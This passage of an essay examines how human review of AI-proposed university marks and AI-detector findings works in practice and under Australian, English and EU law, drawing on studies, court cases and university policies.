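Reviewers can also protect themselves by overriding the system. A lecturer who raised every 58 to a 60 would avoid many appeals, whether or not the essays deserved it. A tutor who fears blame for missing a struggling student might ignore every low-risk rating and call the whole year group. Liu and Wu raise a similar concern about doctors who bear most of the liability for AI-assisted decisions, though their experiment did not test it directly. Hall's (2015) review of workplace research cites studies that linked accountability to flawed performance evaluations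 and more age stereotyping.

Strict individual accountability could also keep a university from hearing about the uniform errors it most needs to know about. Suppose the lecturer notices, a week after the university releases the marks, that essays with long quotations all did badly. Reporting this may help every affected student, but it also reveals that he signed the marks without spotting the pattern. *Accountability* (Tetlock, 1985) described people tailoring their accounts to an audience whose expectations they can predict. Later commentators have applied this to incident investigations, in which staff may give whatever version protects them best. That application is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who check AI marks.

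### What a signature can change

With a sign-off rule, the appeal panel at least knows whom to call. The rule may also lead some lecturers to read scripts they would otherwise have approved unread. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without consulting easily available evidence from people who follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. It treats the first failure as plausibly negligent. Accountability seems more likely to help with that failure than with the second. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them and still stayed too close to the suggested mark.

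Any improvement may also fade. Spatola reports in *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press) that people who used systems designed to give direct answers relied on them more over time and became worse at detecting even obvious errors. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considered calls for more accountability in US intelligence work, called accountability "no panacea" and recommended carefully phased field trials. A university could run a similar trial by making reviewers answerable in some modules first and comparing the errors that remain.

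Requiring a signature also doesn't give the lecturer more than his three minutes. He can respond to the extra responsibility by skimming more anxiously or by reading the essay in his own time. If he reads it in his own time, the marks may improve while the workload plan shows the same saving, and the university may conclude that three minutes was enough.

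## Where do university rules leave no one able to answer?

Even with three minutes per essay, the lecturer might notice that every essay with long quotations has a low mark. He would then need to know who can hold back the whole batch, what evidence that person will want, and whom he can go to if that person refuses. A policy stating that he "remains responsible for the final mark" covers none of this.

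### Testing the rules with harder cases

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) examined whether the published rules of five universities in Western Australia would produce an answer as AI took over more of a task. The study covers 133 public documents. Besides AI policies, they include rules on assessment, appeals, privacy, procurement and delegated powers, because people often have to combine several documents to find out what happens next. Poudyal fixed the collection on 20 July 2026, before judging any cases.

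The 15 scenarios cover five kinds of activity: assessed work, representing a student, group work, research, and systems that store information about students over time. Each activity appears at three levels. At the lowest level, AI assists someone who keeps real control. At the middle level, a person delegates a limited task, sets the goal and reviews the output. At the highest level, the AI system has standing authority or acts with little review at the time. In one sequence, an AI system remembers a student's work within a single course, then builds a profile of her across courses, then acts as a permanent agent across several university systems. Applying the 15 scenarios to five universities gave 75 cases.

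Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six dimensions:

- Scope recognition: do the documents cover this actor, action and setting?
- Authority allocation: does a named person or body have the power to decide, and criteria to apply?
- Normative coherence: are the rules compatible with one another?
- Procedural actionability: can the person affected follow an ordered set of steps?
- Safeguard coverage: do the rules protect the rights at stake?
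- Adaptive capacity: can the university notice changes and revise its rules?

Averaging the six scores would be misleading. One university's documents might score 3 for scope, coherence, procedure and safeguards, 2 for adaptation, and 1 for authority because they name only "the faculty" as responsible. The average is 2.5, yet nobody has clear authority to decide the case. Another university might score 2 on all six dimensions. Its average is lower, but a student there could get a decision and appeal against it. Poudyal therefore treats the dimensions as links in a chain, so a high score on one can't make up for a failure on another.

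A case counts as resolved if the rules prescribe an answer and meet a high standard on every dimension except adaptation. It counts as resolved through structured discretion if the rules leave the answer to a named authority that decides by stated criteria, through a reachable procedure, with a route for review. The second university in the example would qualify. A case is indeterminate if any essential link is missing or the evidence meets neither standard. Poudyal did not treat silence in the documents as permission or as a ban.

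| What the AI does | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts alone | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Of the 75 cases, 55 were indeterminate. The rules provided a governed pathway, meaning either of the other two outcomes, in 16 of the 25 cases where AI assisted, four of the 25 where it had a delegated task, and none of the 25 where it acted alone.

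The last of these results is the least surprising. In one of the scenarios, an AI system represents a student in an appeal by itself, and universities understandably may not have a rule for that yet. Poudyal calls such scenarios stress conditions and does not predict that universities will adopt them. The nine failures where AI only assists are more worrying. For example, all five universities lacked a complete pathway for a student who privately uses AI to help with lectures.

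For assessed work, four of the five universities had a complete answer when a student delegated the work to AI, but only two did when AI helped with drafting. Existing rules on authorship can deal with work that a student didn't produce, but are presumably less useful for deciding how much help is too much.

None of the scenarios involves a system that proposes marks, but the history department's arrangement counts as delegation under Poudyal's definitions because the software does a limited task and the lecturer reviews the result. If he signs without reading, the arrangement is closer in practice to AI acting alone. Marking has long-established roles and procedures, so the rules might cover it better than they covered the delegated tasks in the study, but nobody has tested this.

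### A name without the means to decide

The most common failure was an authority gap, which Poudyal found in 50 cases. In each, the documents named a responsible role but without adequate criteria or process. This was the only outright failure in 30 of them. Nineteen cases lacked a critical safeguard, 15 fell outside the documents altogether and 13 had no usable procedure. Poudyal found no direct contradictions between current rules, so the universities' principles were reasonably consistent even where nobody could act on them.

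All 25 cases at the highest level of autonomy had an authority gap. Each university could identify someone responsible but had not equipped that person to decide.

Rules that name a lecturer as responsible but give him no criteria to apply and no procedure for raising a problem are arguably worse than rules that name nobody. If nobody is named, the student can at least see that the university has left something out. An appeal panel that has a lecturer to question may not notice what the rules failed to give him. He could then easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure he had little control over.

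Structured discretion would give the lecturer a better way to challenge the marks. Suppose the chair of the examination board may hold back a batch of marks if a marker shows that one feature of the essays is lowering the marks without academic justification. The lecturer submits six scripts, the chair must decide within two days, and the lecturer can appeal a refusal to the dean. The rule still leaves the chair to judge whether six scripts are enough and whether the pattern is real. But if the chair gets it wrong, a student can find out who decided and on what grounds.

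Smith suggests that governing bodies ask who owns each important AI system, who can change its parameters, and what recourse people have if it seems to be wrong. These are good questions, but a university could answer the first two with job titles and still have the gap that Poudyal found. It also has to establish how the people in those jobs should decide.

The 50 authority gaps depend on one researcher's judgement. Poudyal wrote the scenarios, scored all 75 cases and audited the scores without a second coder. The scoring rules are deliberately strict, and Poudyal says they still need outside validation. The study also used only public documents, so a university may appear indeterminate even if it has a clear internal procedure or a registrar who resolves cases by telephone. Such arrangements would help staff more than students, who can't easily use a procedure they don't know about. The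 five universities do not represent all of Australia, although CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* refers to a separate 2026 analysis that also found most Australian universities had AI policies but significant gaps in putting them into practice.

### Academic judgement in England

In England, a student who has been through her university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so it can't decide what mark an essay deserved.

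The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. This normally includes marks, degree classifications and whether feedback is adequate. A judgement does not qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can still examine the facts, how the university considered the evidence, the fairness of its procedures, and any sign of bias.

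In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose the protection that academic judgement gives them if they use AI in marking. He reasons that the protection exists because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student who can't dispute that view can still dispute whether anyone formed one, because that is a question of fact, which academic judgement doesn't cover. If software proposed a mark of 58 and the lecturer merely signed it off, the university may have no academic judgement to rely on.

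The closest case the OIA has published, CS072506, concerns feedback. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an MBA student's complaint that their dissertation feedback was too generic to be useful, and that a detection tool showed AI had written part of it. The university replied that no one had used AI, and that its markers worked from a standard scheme and template. The OIA did not uphold the complaint. It thought the university had reasonably given more weight to the marker's account of their marking than to an unreliable detector. The university had also followed its marking procedures, with a second marker and an external examiner's report to support it.

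The OIA would not review the part of the complaint about the quality of the feedback, which it treated as academic judgement. But it did consider the evidence about how the marker had done the work, which supports Dickinson's view that how the work was done is a question of fact.

The rest of Dickinson's argument is an inference. The university in that case denied using AI, so the OIA did not have to decide what happens when a lecturer approves a mark that a machine proposed. Dickinson writes that the defence "presumably" changes once AI is a formal part of marking. Little other evidence exists. When the OIA published its AI cases in July 2025, it said that it had reviewed only a small number and that almost all concerned students' use of AI.

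The inference seems strongest for the lecturer who had the script open for forty seconds. He could hardly claim to have formed an expert view of a 2,000-word essay in that time, and a student could show the OIA the log without asking it to assess her work. Even if the OIA upheld her complaint, it couldn't choose between a 58 and a 61, so the obvious remedy would be to have a historian mark the essay.

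Dickinson's argument is weaker when a lecturer reads the whole essay, thinks it is worth about 61, and settles on 58 because the software suggested that mark. He did form a judgement, and the Act doesn't require it to be independent of other people's suggestions. Second markers, for example, often know the first mark. The OIA would probably treat his 58 as academic judgement, even though anchoring lowered the student's result by about three marks. The argument is therefore a threat to universities whose staff don't read the work, but it gives little help to students whose markers read it and were swayed by the software.

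Dickinson also argues that a university expecting large savings on marking should not count on academic judgement to defend the results. If checking is quick because the academic hasn't redone the thinking, the judgement is no longer theirs.

Applicants are in a weaker position than students. The OIA cannot consider a complaint from someone whose application a university rejected or handled badly, because they never became a student there. If an AI system gave an applicant a low score and an admissions tutor confirmed it, she couldn't ask the OIA to check whether the tutor had read her application. She would have to rely on the university's own complaints process, the courts, or any rights she has under data protection law.

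### What Melbourne and Sydney allow

The University of Melbourne and the University of Sydney have given opposite answers to whether a lecturer should see a proposed mark at all.

The University of Melbourne has allowed staff to use new AI systems in evaluating students' work since the first semester of 2024, according to its *GenAI for Assessment of Student Submissions*. The university's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* sets out the conditions. Staff must review the outputs and remain responsible for any academic judgement, and they may not let a generative AI tool allocate marks by itself. Before using one of the university's secure tools for this, a lecturer needs the endorsement of the faculty's associate dean for teaching and learning. The lecturer must also tell students what the tool is for and how to opt out and rely solely on the academic judgement of staff.

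The University of Sydney's *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?* bars staff from using AI "at any stage" to derive or determine marks for work that counts towards a final grade. A human marker must also decide on the first version of the feedback, though approved AI tools may then polish the wording or suggest additions. For work that doesn't count, staff may use AI to generate marks and feedback if the university has approved the tool and they explain its use to students.

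Both sets of rules appear to be current, since Poudyal cites them as such in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026). Poudyal argues that universities should reconsider a tool when an update changes what it does.

At Melbourne, then, the history lecturer could use the marking system with the associate dean's endorsement, and the 58 could appear on his screen. The rules name a person to approve the tool and a person to answer for the mark, which is more than a general promise of human oversight. They are less clear about how either should decide. The associate dean is to consider the "local curriculum context", but the guidelines give no grounds for refusing. Staff must "review" the outputs, but the guidelines don't specify whether this means reading the essay. The prompts and inputs must be "well understood and managed", but the guidelines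 don't specify who has to understand them, so again no one may be responsible for looking out for something like the quotation penalty.

The opt-out helps students who use it, because their work is marked by someone who has never seen the AI's suggestion, and they don't have to prove first that anything went wrong. But they have to decide before they know their mark, and opting out may feel risky if they worry about annoying their marker.

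The 58 would never appear at the University of Sydney, where human markers have to work out each mark personally and are "100% responsible" for every mark and comment a student receives. This may be fairer to markers in practice, although it sounds harsher than anything at Melbourne, because they have about as much control over the mark as they did before AI arrived. They can also give the student the reasons they used to decide the mark.

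Under this approach, Sydney gives up nearly all the time that AI might save on marking. It also has to trust its staff. If a marker pastes an essay into a chatbot and copies out the mark, a student who suspects it will have much the same difficulty as the MBA student, with a detection result to set against the marker's denial.

The ban also leaves a smaller gap in work that doesn't count towards the final grade. Staff must review AI-generated marks "regularly", but they don't have to review each one. A student could receive a practice mark that no person has looked at and revise her next essay in response to it.

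The University of Sydney's more recent strategy, *Education in the age of AI* (2026), commits it to "explicit human accountability for AI-informed decisions". This would cover much more than marking, including flags for at-risk students. Poudyal's 50 authority gaps occurred at universities that also had respectable principles, so Sydney would still have to establish who answers for a missed at-risk student, what that person should have done, and where the student can complain.

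### A finding that nobody seems to have made

The gap between naming someone and having someone decide caused trouble at Adelphi University, a private university in New York. The trial court judgment in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) describes the case in enough detail to trace who did what.

In November 2024 a first-year student with autism submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. A tutor on a university support programme had helped with it. The professor gave the essay zero. He ran it through Turnitin, whose AI detector scored it 100 per cent, then met the student, who denied that AI had written it. The same day the professor reported the student to the academic integrity officer and recommended a three-hour course on avoiding such problems. The student sent the officer a written denial, with results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI authorship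 at zero.

On 3 December the officer notified the student that the professor "has found you responsible". The next day the professor emailed the student, saying he had expected the officer's team to consider the file and decide for itself. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He encouraged the student to contest it.

The professor thought he had made a report, but the officer treated it as a finding. Each believed the other had made the decision, and the only clear conclusion was the detector's output. Both men had defined roles, so defining roles is not enough to ensure that someone makes the decision.

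The student appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and that the evidence met the university's standards. The student had to attend a plagiarism workshop or have his registration put on hold.

He went to court instead. New York judges give private universities wide discretion over discipline, and ask mainly whether they acted rationally and followed their own rules. On 28 January 2026, almost fourteen months after the finding, Justice Marber annulled the finding and the rejection of the appeal, and ordered the university to clear the student's record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. The university had also denied the student an adviser of his choice and ignored his evidence. She wrote that letting the officer hear an appeal against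 his own decision made the right of appeal meaningless.

The court did not decide who wrote the essay. The student's detectors may have been no more reliable than the professor's, and the OIA was right to be wary of such evidence in the MBA case. Marber objected that the officer had not considered the student's detector evidence at all.

Anyone at Adelphi would have found it hard to explain the 100 per cent score. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a law firm's guidance note, points out that a plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, whereas an AI detector flags patterns such as uniform sentences and gives a percentage. A panel can compare an essay with a source, but a percentage gives it nothing comparable to check. If a finding is based only on the score, the person who signs it can't give the student a better reason.

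Steptoe contrasts the case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student over alleged AI use in an exam. His professor compared the exam with his earlier writing and pointed to ideas that the course hadn't covered. The student could dispute these reasons, and he had detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The court dismissed his complaint. The dismissal doesn't prove that the professor was right about the exam, but someone had made the accusation on grounds they could defend.

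### Rules against relying on the detector alone

Many universities now tell staff not to rely on an AI-detection score alone. Students at Australian Catholic University (ACU) had reason to doubt that this rule was enough. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence.

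Emails and other documents obtained by Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, indicated that staff at Australian Catholic University (ACU) regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript said "results withheld", which she believes is part of why she didn't get a graduate job. Even if the university eventually dismissed every weak case, a student could suffer considerable harm before anyone with the authority to dismiss her case reviewed it.

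ACU corrected its approach by removing the AI score. In *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), ACU told staff that they would not be able to see AI percentages after 17 March 2025 and should support any referral with appropriate evidence. Lecturers who suspect a student of using AI now have to find their own evidence.

The University of Melbourne kept the detector but ruled that its report alone isn't enough for an allegation. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the university's student magazine, Farrago, describes a student who faced an allegation four months after submitting an essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50 per cent. The hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, whether the student knew why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the case a week later.

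The referencing was presumably the additional evidence that the rule requires, so the staff may well have followed the rule. An anonymous tutor told Farrago why they might not have looked further. The tutor said the university pays markers for 30 minutes per essay, but properly investigating whether AI wrote one takes about two hours. This is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, a tutor who wants better evidence has to do most of the work unpaid.

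## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Whether a university breaks the law by relying on its markers' unpaid work depends on the country and on what the AI system does. The European Union has the most detailed rules on human reviewers, but the important ones don't apply until December 2027. Data protection law applies now, though its rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions that no person has properly reviewed.

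The EU's rules wouldn't normally cover a British university marking its own students in Britain, so suppose the history lecturer works in Dublin, with the same software and the same ninety essays. A 58 can fall just short of an upper second there too.

### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies its rules on human oversight only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for four educational uses: deciding who gets admitted, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education suits someone, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page lists systems that propose grades for work counting towards a final evaluation among its examples, so the Dublin marking system is high-risk.

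Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, so a high-risk marking system remains high-risk even if a lecturer signs the mark. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's note *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*, this is because a reviewer can't change the system's intended purpose.

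However, software may be exempt from the full rules if it only checks marks the lecturer has already given. The Commission's examples exempt a tool that compares a lecturer's finished marks with his usual pattern and passes any oddities to a human assessor. This seems sensible, because by then he has formed a view. The full rules still apply to software that proposes a mark before he has read the essay. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that vendors decide whether an exemption applies, without an authority checking first. People can also rely too heavily on a tool that is only meant to support them.

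Software that checks coursework for misconduct is mostly outside the list. The Commission includes systems that monitor students during exams, but not those that check submitted assignments for plagiarism, because students write assignments unsupervised. The same reasoning seems to exclude AI detectors like the one at Adelphi, even though they have caused students a lot of trouble. An at-risk dashboard that only prompts a tutor to call a student doesn't obviously fit any of the four uses either.

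### What the vendor and the university will have to do

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between a "provider", which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses it under its own authority. Under these definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the vendor is the provider and the university is the deployer.

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The vendor must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The marking software would have to let the lecturer reject the mark of 58, but Article 14 doesn't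 expressly require it to hide the mark until he has read the essay.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that vendors will only display a warning, which they think wouldn't meet Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective. A warning might well achieve little, since one didn't improve people's choices in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Automation bias also depends on things the vendor can't control, such as how tired the lecturer is and how many essays he has to check before the deadline.

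The university does control his workload, and Article 26 sets out its duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the university must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell students that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. It is unclear whether an unfair penalty for long quotations would be serious enough to trigger this duty.

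Giving a lecturer three minutes per essay looks like a failure to provide the necessary support. But Article 26 preserves the university's freedom to organise its own resources, so the university could argue that it may decide how much time to allow. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 26 together with Article 14, which requires effective oversight. Their reading seems better if the lecturer doesn't have time to read the essay, though the courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

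Even then, a breach could be hard to prove. One wrong mark doesn't show automation bias, since the lecturer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from an expert who examined the conditions of the review, including time stamps for signs of inattention. The forty-second log would help, but the university might no longer have it. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, and a second-year essay may count towards a degree that the student receives eighteen months later.

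Two other provisions are closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the arrangements for oversight and complaints. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The university itself would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so giving the student the lecturer's name wouldn't be enough.

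### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed educational uses. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Some marking systems will have even longer to comply. If a system is already on the market by December 2027, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which would matter to a public university if it counts as such an authority. An update that changed how the software treats quotations might not count as a significant design change, and a vendor would have an incentive to call it maintenance to keep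 the system outside the Act.

Vendors and universities must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July, and they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. So in December 2026, the Dublin university should be doing something to help its lecturer understand AI, but the Act doesn't yet require it to give him the authority to change a mark.

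### How adding a reviewer can switch off the rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in Dublin. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. European regulators read it as a ban with exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. An organisation may take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

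Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a university can avoid it by giving a human enough involvement in the decision. The regulators anticipated this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) welcomed their position that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

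A review counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines' first draft also called for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. For an essay mark, the relevant data surely includes the essay. A lecturer who spent forty seconds on it would fail this test, but one who read it all would probably pass, even if the proposed mark had swayed him.

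This gives universities an incentive to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer misses many errors. If a university releases the AI's marks directly and they are significant enough for Article 22 to apply, it needs one of the exceptions and will usually have to offer a human review to any student who asks. If staff instead read every essay and confirm the marks, and this counts as meaningful involvement, Article 22 does not apply and students lose the specific right to contest an automated decision. Involvement counts as meaningful because of what the reviewer can do and takes into account, not how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewers catch only half of the 50 serious errors in the earlier example, 25 students have a seriously wrong mark and fewer rights under Article 22 than they would have had without a reviewer.

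The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made Article 22 harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency that calculates scores automatically and passes them to banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*. The court thought organisations could circumvent Article 22 if only the bank's step counted as the decision, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

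By this reasoning, if lecturers nearly always confirm the marks the software proposes, it could already have made the decision when it proposed the 58. Laux and Ruschemeier support a broad reading, arguing that a decision can still count as automated when the person responsible has real power to change it, and even when the vendor and the university have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

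Extending the judgment to the essay raises two difficulties. First, the court was concerned about a gap between two organisations, whereas a university that uses a vendor's software to mark its own students' work normally answers for both steps under data protection law. Second, a lecturer who reads every essay and agrees with 97 per cent of the proposed marks isn't obviously drawing strongly on them, and a court would struggle to tell whether he had reached his own view.

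### The British test

A British university that lacks a proper reviewer now faces milder legal consequences. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A university can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health information.

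The threshold resembles the European one. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also uses this phrase in its rules for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO kept the previous version available on its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) page until it finalised the new one, so a university should check which version is current before relying on either.

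In practice, a person must be actively and genuinely involved, have the authority to change the outcome, and be able to influence it before it takes effect, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean*. An appeal panel therefore can't turn an automated mark into a human one afterwards, although it may provide one of the safeguards.

Many organisations seem to fall short of this standard. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, which is fairly similar to university admissions. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO found these employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

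British universities have less reason than European ones to add a reviewer just to escape the rule, because the rule is now less strict for them. English universities still have a reason to insist that the review was genuine, since a rubber-stamped mark may not be protected as academic judgement. The student may want to show the opposite, that the lecturer merely approved the 58, since she may then gain a right to human intervention that she wouldn't have had if he had read her essay.

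This helps her only if the mark is a significant decision. Rejecting an applicant or expelling a student would seem to qualify easily. A three-mark difference on one second-year essay may not, unless it changes her degree classification, so data protection law may offer her only its general rules.

### Why Ofqual's rule stops before university

England has a clear rule against leaving marking to AI, but it applies to qualifications such as A-levels, not university degrees. Ofqual, which regulates those qualifications, told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work did not comply with its regulations. Ofqual (2024) explained that the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. It repeated the rule in its January 2026 working paper, *Principles of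 AI use in marking*.

Ofqual's rule binds about 240 awarding organisations, which issue roughly 11 million certificates a year, but it does not govern university degrees. It required human judgement in marking the history student's A-level essays, but not her university work. Banning AI as the *sole* marker also leaves open how much the human marker has to do. The word "solely" causes the same difficulty in data protection law.

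### Who would have to answer for the 58

None of these laws makes the lecturer personally answerable to the student for her mark. The AI Act's duties fall on the vendor and the university. Under the GDPR, the university is normally the "controller", the body responsible for how it uses students' data, and the lecturer acts on its behalf. His duty to explain the mark of 58 comes from his contract and the university's policies.

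In some respects, the AI Act treats the human reviewer as someone to whom the university has duties. Once Article 26 applies, a lecturer in Dublin could tell the appeal panel that the law required his employer to give him training, authority and support, and that three minutes per essay was not support. The panel might then question whoever set that time allowance. But Article 26 doesn't expressly protect him from discipline, so he could still take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, even if the university had broken the law.

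A university that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a marking system may become the provider under Article 25, taking on the vendor's duties as well as its own. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documentation and testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

The lecturer's legal position is less safe if he pastes the essays into his own chatbot account without permission. He may then be using the AI system under his own authority, which would make him a deployer, and he might also be a controller of the students' data. He could conceivably count as a provider too, because he would be using a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose. The definitions don't clearly rule this out, though it seems unlikely that anyone meant to require a quality management system and an EU declaration of conformity from an individual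 lecturer.

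## Which review procedures keep human judgement real?

The AI Act will oblige the Dublin university to give its lecturer training, authority and support, but it leaves the department to decide whether he sees the mark of 58 before or after he reads the essay, how long he gets, and what happens when he disagrees.

### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way of reducing risk and set four conditions for an effective reviewer. One is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. They call an override that everyone else ignores a "pseudo-option". Another is epistemic access, which means knowing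 enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.

Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. A reviewer can lose it through lack of sleep or because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the system worse.

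On this account, the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If that is right, a university can't hold the lecturer responsible for missing an error if it denied him what he needed to catch it. With only three minutes per essay, he lacks epistemic access, though he is still responsible for speaking up about the time limit.

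The four conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough. They also describe the reviewer's position, not the results. A lecturer could seem to meet all four and still leave too many marks near the AI's suggestion. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A university needs to know whether the conditions are met, because they bear on whether it can fairly blame the lecturer, but it also needs the results to tell whether its students are better off.

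### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted people to stay in control but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed such an account from a philosophical theory of free will. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough for control, since a person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

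Their account has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who has a "proper moral understanding" of the system's actions. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes that phrase from the original account.

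Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe tracking in a way that a history department could test. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Someone could replace an essay's paraphrases with long quotations that leave the argument unchanged. If a historian sees no reason to change the mark but the software takes off three points, the software is responding to something that isn't an academic reason. However, the mark should fall if someone deletes the evidence for the essay's main claim.

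Tracing is harder to satisfy. The vendor's engineer understands the update but has never seen the student's essay, while the lecturer understands what the mark means for the student but not how the software produced it. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability requires at least one person with both decisive control and informed understanding. In marking, the easiest way to meet this requirement is probably to let the lecturer's own judgement settle the mark, because he then needs to understand only the essay and not the software.

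*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that meaningful human control remains a vague and contested concept in law. It is also unclear which reasons count. For example, a department may want this year's average mark to match last year's, and software could follow that wish very well, but the wish is hardly a reason to lower a particular student's mark.

### Looking beyond the single case

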